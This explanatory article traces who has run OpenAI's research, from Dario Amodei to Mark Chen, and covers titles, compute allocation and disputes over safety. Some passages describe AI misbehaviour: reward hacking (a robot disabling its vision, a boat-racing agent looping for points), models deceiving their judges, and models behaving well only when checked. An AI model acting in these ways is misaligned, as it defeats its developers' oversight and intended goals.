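# Who has run OpenAI's research day to day, from Dario Amodei to Mark Chen

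## Which posts run OpenAI's research, and who has held them?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It now has thousands of employees, about 500 of them in its research organisation. Four people have managed its researchers: Dario Amodei, Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Mark Chen, who has been chief research officer since March 2025. The title has changed with almost every holder, so "research head" here means whoever manages the research organisation at a given time.

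The research head works alongside a chief scientist, the executive who sets the company's long-range scientific direction. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, was chief scientist until May 2024. On 14 May, OpenAI (2024) announced his departure and named Jakub Pachocki as his successor.

Both Chen and Pachocki came through a summer in 2026 that removed a good part of the company's senior management. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed among the departed the second-in-command Fidji Simo, the former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, the chief revenue officer Denise Dresser and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Neither research leader was on the list, and at the end of September Chen was still answering to the press for OpenAI's research. (The abbreviation "CRO" is best avoided with this company, since it fits both the chief research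 officer and the chief revenue officer.)

Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. Research heads divide it among projects, and a share of it can matter more to a team than money. When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people, it promised the team 20% of the company's compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).

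Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety systems is an organisation within OpenAI that tests models for dangerous abilities and builds protections against misuse. The two overlap. Heidecke ran safety systems from 2024 until July 2026. According to The Next Web, his portfolio included model alignment, evaluations of potentially dangerous capabilities, and rule-based reward systems, in which written rules help to score a model's answers during training. Since July 2026 the safety teams have reported to a vice president within research.

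### Holders and dates

When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015, it named Sutskever, later its chief scientist, as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, along with seven other founding engineers and scientists. In a group of nine, the person who chose the scientific problems could also manage the people working on them, so there was no separate research head.

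Amodei arrived that year from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that he was leaving "after nearly five years". In the same text, Sam Altman, the chief executive, thanked him for four and a half, which puts his arrival around the middle of 2016. He became research director and then VP of Research, the title he held when he left. The dates of those two promotions are less clear. OpenAI's farewell gives only the final title. Amodei writes on his own website that he was Vice President of Research at OpenAI, "where he led the development" of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he gives no dates. He could have led the work on GPT-2 under his earlier title, so that sentence doesn't establish that he was already vice president at the time.

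When OpenAI announced his exit, it also promoted Murati to senior vice president of Research, Product, and Partnerships. Her job was wider than his, covering product development and outside partnerships as well as research, and Altman described making AI safer as "a key part of Mira's new role". She later became chief technology officer, a post she held until she left in September 2024. heise online's *All about global growth* reported the following March that OpenAI had chosen not to fill it.

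McGrew was VP of Research and then chief research officer, and he left in the same month as Murati. The start of his tenure is the least certain date in the sequence. OpenAI's December 2020 announcement and its March 2025 leadership announcement establish the dates of his predecessor and his successor, but neither mentions him. For part of the period, he managed the researchers while Murati was the company's senior technical executive, so he did not simply replace her.

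Chen joined OpenAI in 2018. A 2023 speaker page at MIT Technology Review lists him as Head of Frontiers Research, working on reasoning and on models that handle images as well as text. After McGrew left, Chen led the research organisation as senior vice president of research, which Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update* gives as his last title before his 2025 promotion. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates*, dated 24 March 2025, Altman wrote that Chen had "stepped into an expanded role as Chief Research Officer". The wording suggests that the promotion enlarged a job he already had, so the date of the new title does not mark when he took over.

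| Name | Exact title | Start | End | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | VP of Research | In post by December 2020; at OpenAI from about mid-2016 | Exit announced 29 December 2020 | OpenAI, December 2020; Amodei for the title |
| Mira Murati | Senior vice president of Research, Product, and Partnerships | Announced 29 December 2020 | Later chief technology officer; left September 2024 | OpenAI, December 2020; heise online for the later post |
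| Bob McGrew | VP of Research, then chief research officer | In post by September 2024; earlier dates not fixed | September 2024 | heise online for the exit only |
| Mark Chen | Senior vice president of research | September 2024, after McGrew's exit | March 2025 | Thurrott for the title |
| Mark Chen | Chief Research Officer | Announced 24 March 2025 | In post | OpenAI, March 2025; The Next Web for July 2026 |

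### What a research head does, and what a chief scientist does

In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, a December 2025 podcast interview, Chen said the job involves working out the research organisation's priorities and being accountable for whether the chosen work gets done.

Every one to two months, Chen and Pachocki review a large spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one as well as they can, and rank them. The ranking affects how much compute each project gets. Chen said that researchers need to hear the core priorities stated explicitly, and that dividing compute is another way to communicate them. Teams lobby for compute, and he described people trying "to make backroom deals" for GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. He said the hardest part is telling a team that the company cannot fund its project at the moment.

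With 500 people and 300 projects, the average is fewer than two people per project. A few very large efforts, such as training the next main model, must occupy many of the staff, so many of the other projects probably have one researcher or a handful. For them, a low ranking can mean that their idea is delayed or dropped. Chen also said that exploratory research takes more compute than training the finished models, but this describes the total, not how it is divided among exploratory researchers. TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) describes researchers outside language models whose requests OpenAI had refused or cut back, and an unnamed person quoted in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* said that life away from the central teams "becomes increasingly political". In response, Chen told the Financial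 Times that OpenAI remains committed to long-term foundational research.

The research head is also responsible for hiring and retention. Chen told Core Memory that he tries to identify and keep the people the organisation cannot do without, rather than everyone, and to trust its ability to develop new talent. The job also includes maintaining morale. Chen said that researchers have good months and bad months, and that a manager has to stop a run of failed experiments from undermining their confidence.

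The research head is also involved when a model moves from research to the product teams. In March 2025, Altman announced that Chen would integrate research and product development tightly so that results would reach users faster. In a July 2026 memo quoted by The Next Web, Chen wrote that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Both texts place the research head close to the decision that a model is ready, but neither establishes who makes the final decision. It is therefore unclear whether a chief research officer can release a model, or hold one back, on his own authority.

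A chief scientist's job is to judge which lines of research will matter years ahead, and in principle that doesn't require managing a budget or a staff. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are an example. In theory, the chief scientist would decide that language models should learn to reason, even while existing training methods were still producing gains, and the research head would find the researchers and chips. But Chen told Core Memory that "we bet" on reasoning more than two years earlier, against prevailing opinion, and he did not distinguish who had believed in the idea from who had supplied the resources.

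OpenAI has never cleanly separated the chief scientist's job from that of running research day to day. Its farewell to Amodei described him as working with Sutskever "as co-leader in setting the direction for our research", which is close to a definition of the chief scientist's job. Five years later, Pachocki, the chief scientist, was taking part in day-to-day management by ranking projects one by one with Chen. The two also spent about six months in 2025 strengthening pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Chen said this work included assembling the team as well as choosing what it should concentrate on.

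The overlap seems hard to avoid while compute is scarce. Ranking 300 projects requires a view about where the science is going, and allocating chips by that ranking puts the view into effect. The research head therefore needs such a view, and if the chief scientist stayed out of the ranking, his long-range direction would depend on someone else's monthly choices.

These two executives do not decide alone. In March 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that he wanted to focus more on "leading research and product efforts", heise online reported. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told reporters in July 2026 that during the previous year he had been "very focused" on compute and on "the model execution side", according to Axios. At least four senior people therefore had a role in research or its resources during 2025, so a job title alone is weak evidence of who made a particular decision, including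 one about safety.

### How "VP of Research" became a rank

In December 2020, "VP of Research" meant the person who ran research. OpenAI used it for Amodei as the name of a single post, and mentioned his partnership with Sutskever alongside it. The title lost that meaning as the organisation grew and added higher titles. Murati's promotion already gave her a title with "senior" in it. McGrew moved from vice president to chief research officer, and Chen moved from senior vice president to the same post. Below them, vice presidents came to each lead one part of the research programme.

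Barret Zoph and Jerry Tworek were both vice presidents of research, but neither held the post that Amodei had held. Zoph was responsible for post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as they want. He left in September 2024, at the same time as McGrew, who was then the research head. Tworek led work on reasoning models and left in January 2026, when Chen was in charge of research. A headline about a departing "VP of research" could easily give the impression that Amodei's old post had become vacant.

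In its report on the March 2025 changes, heise online mistakenly called McGrew and Zoph "former Chief Scientists". Neither held that post; Sutskever was chief scientist until May 2024, when Pachocki succeeded him. The mistake matters a little because it makes a fairly stable post look chaotic, with four holders within a year.

Mia Glaese, already a vice president of research and head of alignment, became VP of Research and Safety when Chen reorganised the teams in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, which cited Wired's account of his memo. Saachi Jain took over safety systems on an interim basis, and the safety teams now report to Glaese, who ranks below Chen.

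## What did Dario Amodei do as research head, and why did he leave?

Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016 to work on safety. A year later, when OpenAI had about 55 staff, its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third researcher due within weeks (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). Amodei told Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that he wanted to stay at OpenAI until someone built AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people at most kinds of thinking). In November 2017, TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* introduced him as team lead for safety research.

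### The two safety papers

Amodei wrote the earlier of his two main safety papers at Google Brain, with five co-authors. He told Wiblin that most writing on AI safety had been too abstract to act on, while many machine learning researchers thought the subject was about machines rebelling against their makers. He wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems and that would still matter in much stronger ones.

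Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, define an accident as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They illustrate five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
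- **Scalable oversight:** people can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback that a stray phone is not rubbish.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed remedies and described their flaws. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalise the robot for every difference between the room now and the room at the start, but the robot would then resist changes that other people made. The designer could instead compare the room with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer could also penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings. But on one standard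 measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as a single bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone.

OpenAI soon saw a real case of reward hacking in a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the agent circled in a lagoon full of targets without finishing the race.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases, concentrating on aspects that existing frameworks handle poorly. The original scheme sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so it does not cover a company's decision to release a system too early. Much of the later argument about safety at OpenAI concerned decisions of that kind.

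The 2017 paper deals with goals that nobody knows how to write down. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward, which is usually a score from a formula. A program can easily check who won a game of chess, but not whether a conversation went well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with a model of people's choices. Three of the six authors, including Amodei, worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their method is a loop:

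1. The agent acts, more or less at random to begin with, and the software selects pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or marks the pair as impossible to compare.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn as much predicted reward as possible, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

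The reward model gives a number to each moment in a clip, and the numbers add up to a total. If the totals for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's total is higher by one, it is about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. The calculation also includes an assumed 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people sometimes click carelessly even when the comparison is easy.

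In the main experiment, the agents never saw the real score. With 700 human comparisons, they nearly matched agents trained on that score in eight simulated robotics tasks. A typical comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

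The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no formula. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

The method could fail when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training. A Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely. People therefore have to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it changes. Amodei described the work to Wiblin as "one little bit of progress" on one safety problem, and mentioned the danger of AI systems tricking their judges.

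On his website, Amodei now calls himself the "co-inventor" of the method, which most people know as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, he and his co-authors described their contribution more modestly, as scaling the idea up to deep neural networks, and cited many earlier experiments with human ratings and rankings. That was still a large step, and OpenAI later used a version of the method to post-train ChatGPT.

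### From safety lead to research head

Amodei's move into management is less well documented than his papers. The fullest account is Keach Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, which The Wall Street Journal published in March 2026. Much of what follows comes from the recollections of Hagey's sources, who were current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to their leaders, most of whom the article doesn't name.

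Amodei was research director when Alec Radford laid the groundwork for the GPT language models. Amodei's sister Daniela led the language project with Radford, and Amodei refused to let Greg Brockman join it. Altman lobbied on Brockman's behalf, Daniela offered to step down rather than accept him, and Amodei listed his objections at a staff meeting. One was that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman, and Radford was mortified to hear this used as an argument. Altman and Brockman eventually gave in. If Hagey's sources are right, the research director could keep a founder off the company's most important project, though only after a fight with the chief executive.

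In 2019 Amodei asked to become vice president of research. Hagey quotes an email from that November in which Altman told the board that Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Altman wrote, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". The email's date suggests that Amodei led most of the work on GPT-2 as research director and the work on GPT-3 as vice president.

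Amodei also continued to support colleagues who raised safety concerns. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, told jurors in 2026 that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had once called him a jackass for describing Musk's rush towards AGI as reckless. Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a trophy with a golden jackass on it, inscribed with a message to never stop being "a jackass for safety", according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026).

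### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and could write coherent paragraphs and attempt translation and summaries without special training for those tasks. OpenAI feared malicious uses, so it first released only a much smaller version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

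*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the dangers OpenAI had in mind: fake news, emails that impersonate real people, and automated abuse on social media. Between releases, OpenAI monitored online forums and worked with four outside institutions that studied misuse, bias and ways to detect machine-written text. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but most lacked the skill to carry it out, and there was minimal evidence that anyone had done so. The paper warns that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe.

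Many academics thought the caution was for show. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among language researchers the day after the announcement. Some argued that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press coverage. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that researchers were still split over whether withholding the model had been a "smart precaution" or a "publicity stunt".

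The lack of misuse doesn't settle that argument, because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous. It is clearer that withholding a model works only for a limited time. A group at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommend staged release, but also that when Stability AI tried it with an image generator in 2022, the model leaked 12 days after the company first offered hosted access.

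OpenAI presented staged release as the organisation's policy, and it is hard to say how much of it was Amodei's. He co-wrote the February announcement but not the later report, which had 15 authors.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and let customers send text to it through an API, an interface for other companies' software, which let OpenAI cut off abusive users. OpenAI said that December that the API was also its first commercial product, so the company was now selling access to its research head's main project.

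### Does safety research need the most capable models?

In 2017 Amodei had explained to Wiblin why a laboratory worried about AI should build it. He said OpenAI's general view was that safety researchers had to be "at the forefront of AI". He distrusted long chains of reasoning that nobody could test, and working on the newest systems lets researchers see how those systems fail. A laboratory that builds the final system is also in a better position to put safety measures into it.

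The objection to frontier research is that it brings dangerous systems closer and pushes competitors to hurry. Amodei agreed that more time is always better from a pure safety standpoint, but thought the hardest problems might become solvable only in the last couple of years before AGI. In that case, delay would only postpone the rush to solve them. He hoped that friendships between leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind would help avoid a race, but admitted that extending that cooperation to many more organisations would not be easy.

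He also said that the speed of progress was "not a variable that I have a lot of control over". This was reasonable when he led a two-person safety team, but it became much less convincing once he ran the research behind GPT-3.

Events after GPT-2 support both sides. Students copied it, the software company Salesforce released its own language model, and OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that larger models had appeared since August. But some others became more cautious. Solaiman and colleagues report that the developers of another text generator, GROVER, chose to release it gradually, and that a student in Munich who had planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 changed his mind after talking to researchers. Nobody can say how much later the larger models would have come without GPT-2. The frontier argument seems strongest when a laboratory has a credible way to stop racing, and OpenAI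 had promised one.

### The Microsoft veto

OpenAI's 2018 charter included what staff called the merge-and-assist clause. Under it, OpenAI would stop competing with and start helping any safety-minded project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The clause became central to Amodei's private notes, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described in The New Yorker in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the magazine had drawn on memos by both Amodei and Sutskever.

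The blogger thezvi quotes long passages of the article in *OpenAI #16*. While OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's 2019 investment, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving merge-and-assist at the top. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud, and another colleague had to confirm it. Amodei told the magazine, "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

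Altman says he doesn't remember that confrontation, but in the reply thezvi quotes, he doesn't dispute the veto itself. The "eighty per cent" is Amodei's judgement. A veto on mergers would not have prevented OpenAI from dropping out of the race or helping another project in other ways, but it did let an investor block the most complete way of keeping the promise.

### Why he left

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI gave a brief, friendly explanation, saying that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei had already told staff that he was proud of their work together and that they shared the goal of safe AGI. Such farewells are poor evidence about a quarrel, but the stated reason agrees with a long memo that Hagey says Amodei wrote in his final weeks. In it he contrasted "market companies", which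 do good by selling products, with "public-good companies", which do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

Amodei's private notes are much harsher. "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," he wrote, in a line thezvi quotes from The New Yorker. He also described a meeting at which Altman told him and Daniela that a senior executive had reported them for plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied it, and Altman then denied having made the accusation. Hagey tells nearly the same story, dates it to a few months after the November 2019 promotion, and says the accusation was that they had encouraged colleagues to send the board negative feedback about Altman. Altman told The New Yorker that this was not quite how he remembered it and that he had accused them only of "political behavior". The exact words are therefore disputed,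 but the meeting is fairly well established, although the two articles may rest on some of the same people's memories.

Sutskever's account puts more of the blame on Amodei. In October 2025, he testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and a lawyer asked him about a memo he had sent to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. In it, he had written that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he had criticised Altman for not taking a firm position. Sutskever testified that Altman should have rejected Amodei's conditions outright. But he also said he lacked "precise enough knowledge" of what they were, so his testimony is good evidence of what he believed but weaker evidence of what Amodei demanded. He also had a personal stake, because as chief scientist he would have had much less authority if Amodei had run all the research.

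Hagey's sources describe similar demands, but none that amounted to dismissal. When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could remove Altman himself as chief executive. All three later confirmed the arrangement to The New Yorker, although Brockman called it informal. Near the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to persuade him to stay. Amodei said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

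The hostility came from a dispute over safety as well as a personal one. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling AGI to governments, including those of Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. Brockman has since said that he was not serious. After that, Amodei's concern for safety is hard to separate from his desire for power, because he wanted authority partly over people he did not trust with the technology. The 2019 veto would have given him another reason to want that authority, but he stayed for more than a year after finding it, so it can't fully explain why he left.

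Nearly a dozen other employees left with Dario and Daniela Amodei. They founded Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

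## Who ran research after Amodei, and what did Bob McGrew say about safety?

Murati came to research management from product work, whereas Amodei had come from safety research. She had worked at Tesla before joining OpenAI in 2018, and OpenAI said it promoted her in December 2020 partly because she had led the API rollout earlier that year. The company said it was reorganising to integrate research, product and safety more closely.

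### Murati's case for learning by deployment

Murati said in the same announcement that OpenAI would carefully put its models into existing and new products, and so "gain experience with safe deployment". It would also keep publishing research on the effects of AI, whether or not the work helped a product.

A good argument for this approach is that staff can test a model only for the misuse they think of. Customers will find the rest, and it is better if they do so while models are weak. But the approach works badly for a model that could do serious harm before anyone noticed, or one that behaves well only when people can check it.

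It also depends on someone reviewing each model before release. According to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and Altman did not mention this to OpenAI's board during hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

In a video deposition played at the Musk trial in May 2026, Murati said Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, since Sutskever's 2023 memo to the independent directors described a similar episode and a lawyer asked him about GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever testified that he didn't know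 whether it had gone through the safety board, so her testimony doesn't show that OpenAI released it without a review.

By then Murati was chief technology officer. The date of her promotion is uncertain, but Brice (2024), in *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down*, credits her technical leadership for the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Murati described the job as leading "the technical organization". When she left, Altman named six people who would report to him, including the new research head, the chief scientist and the leaders of the applied team, which suggests that some of them had reported to her. He also said he had spent most of the past year on the non-technical side of the company. The research head probably reported to Murati during that period.

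### How McGrew became research head

That research head was McGrew. He had led engineering and product management at Palantir, a data-analysis company, for its first decade, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Former Chief Research Officer of OpenAI Bob McGrew* (2024). He then considered founding a robotics company, and in 2016 he taught a robot to play checkers using vision. He decided the technology was "really far away from any form of commercialization" and joined OpenAI in January 2017, where he worked on the years-long effort to teach a robot to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

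McGrew gave his fullest account of the years that followed in a June 2025 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He recalled sitting with Amodei, Sutskever and Radford in 2020, looking at the newly trained GPT-3. The roadmap seemed fairly obvious to them. More pre-training would produce GPT-4, later models would handle images and eventually operate a computer, and OpenAI was beginning to experiment with letting a model compute for longer before it answered. McGrew said "we" almost throughout, so the interview places him close to the planning of GPT-4 but doesn't show which decisions he made.

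The last of those ideas became o1. McGrew said OpenAI began to develop reasoning seriously in 2021, after Amodei's group had left. He compared the problem to multiplying two five-digit numbers, which most people can do only with a scratch pad. GPT-3 had no real equivalent. A model also couldn't learn the missing steps just by copying people, because most published text contains the finished answer but not the thinking behind it. OpenAI therefore had to train the model to develop a useful chain of thought for itself.

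McGrew was still vice president of research in May 2024, according to Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*. By the launch of o1 in September, he was chief research officer. If the title Kahn gave was current, McGrew was promoted that summer, after Pachocki had replaced Sutskever, and held the higher post for only a few months.

The job took a good deal of diplomacy. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that researchers pick up a habit in academia of fighting over whose name goes first on a paper, so OpenAI sometimes listed the company as first author. A manager also has to ask people to hand a project they love to someone else, or to share credit for a breakthrough they could have made alone. He thought they would agree only if they believed he had their interests at heart. Zoph, who ran post-training, called McGrew "an excellent manager" in his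 own farewell note, so McGrew probably oversaw that team.

### What McGrew said about safety

McGrew said very little publicly about safety while he was in office. PC Gamer's *Look out, OpenAI's latest chatbot hallucinates less and might even count to* quoted him on capability at the launch of o1, when he said OpenAI had spent many months on reasoning because "this is actually the critical breakthrough". His farewell note, printed in full in Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup*, covers reinforcement learning, language models, ChatGPT and o1, which he called the best possible "capstone" to his work, but it doesn't mention safety or alignment. He expressed confidence that Chen and Pachocki would take OpenAI's research "to AGI and beyond".

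Murati's note, from the same day, did mention safety. She wrote that OpenAI had "brought safety research from the theoretical realm into practical applications" and had made its models more robust and aligned. A farewell note is weak evidence of a person's beliefs, and McGrew may have said much more inside the company. But his public statements from those years contain too little to attribute any particular view of alignment to him.

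After leaving OpenAI, Bob McGrew told Sequoia Capital that AGI would rest on three existing ideas: transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models), large-scale pre-training, and reasoning. He didn't list alignment, but the omission means little because he was answering a question about what makes models more intelligent.

McGrew came closest to discussing alignment when he described post-training as giving a model its personality. He considered this harder in one respect than raising intelligence, because progress in mathematics also improves legal reasoning, while a good personality takes a lot of human thought about how the model should act. He said that turning a written specification into actual behaviour was a very hard research problem. OpenAI's safety researchers would consider that part of alignment, but McGrew talked about making the result appealing and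 did not discuss models that might deceive or resist their developers.

He was more direct about security. He said AI makes cyberattacks much easier, so defenders will have to automate as well. His example was Outtake, a security company he had invested in and whose product OpenAI had used. He also warned that a model trained on one customer's data might leak it to another. He wanted people to keep understanding the overall design of software that AI agents write, so that someone could step in when it broke. These are practical concerns about current products, closer to Murati's approach than to the superalignment team's.

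### The dispute over who directed research

By 2023, four people could be described as directing OpenAI's research: Murati, Sutskever, McGrew and Pachocki, who was then research director. It is unclear how Pachocki's role related to McGrew's.

The conflict that reached the board was between Sutskever and Pachocki. In his October 2025 testimony, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run", which he regarded as lying. Gizmodo also reported Sutskever's view that Altman had been undermining Murati. The episode was one of the complaints in Sutskever's 52-page memo to the directors, who fired Altman in November 2023.

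Murati gave similar testimony. She said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026). However, she isn't an independent witness to much of the memo, since Sutskever said most or perhaps all of its screenshots came from her. Sutskever had also been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. But he could speak from his own experience about the conflicting instructions, at least about what Altman had told him.

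Sutskever concluded from these complaints that the board should dismiss Altman, while Murati wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. After the firing, she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. She served as interim chief executive for part of the five days before Altman returned.

McGrew's only known part in the dispute is as a possible witness. Sutskever suggested in his memo that the directors talk to McGrew, and testified that he didn't know whether they had. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI after the crisis, though he was still nominally chief scientist and didn't formally leave for another six months. The superalignment team lost its most powerful leader, and Semafor reported that Pachocki took over Sutskever's duties.

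### The promise of 20% of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether this meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year.

The words "to date" also tie the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and its total was growing. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units then and gave the team 5 of them a year. If it later tripled its capacity to 300 units, those 5 would be less than 2% of the new total. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. On the most generous reading of the promise, that figure alone would not prove that OpenAI broke it.

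Other evidence makes it hard to believe that OpenAI was keeping the promise on a slower schedule. All of Kahn's half-dozen sources said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati. According to The New Yorker, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. She could have told him the compute would come later if that had been OpenAI's plan.

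One researcher told the magazine that most of the team's compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. Team members believed that the company was saving better hardware for work that made money. In the denial that thezvi quotes, OpenAI disputes that reason for the poor hardware but does not address the figure of 1% to 2%. The company did not respond to Kahn.

Kahn's article also connects McGrew to the shortage. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. Managers routinely turned down the superalignment team's flex requests. Kahn's sources said McGrew was the executive who told the team about the refusals, while Murati and others took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn's request for comment.

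Those sources were all anonymous, but there were several, and they had worked with the team or knew its work. Even if they are right, telling teams that their requests have been refused is an ordinary part of a research head's job, and nobody has reported what McGrew argued for when the decisions were made. He may have opposed the requests, or argued for them and lost. Murati's responsibility is clearer because two publications, each with its own sources, describe her part.

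Most of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage grew worse after the November crisis, when the team no longer had Sutskever to argue for it. One said the shortage had existed from the start. In December 2023, the team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, a stand-in for people trying to control AI smarter than themselves. But a source told Kahn that lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

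Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn doesn't say who made that decision, so there is no good reason to attribute it to McGrew.

In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", with more emphasis on models then in development than on theories about future ones. Murati had made a similar case in 2020. Safety researchers kept leaving. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described them as people "individually giving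 up".

### The resignations of September 2024

On 25 September, Murati told staff she was leaving to do her "own exploration". Within hours, Altman announced that McGrew and Zoph were leaving too. McGrew wrote that it was time for a break, and Zoph called his exit a personal decision about his career. None of the three said they were leaving because of a disagreement over safety.

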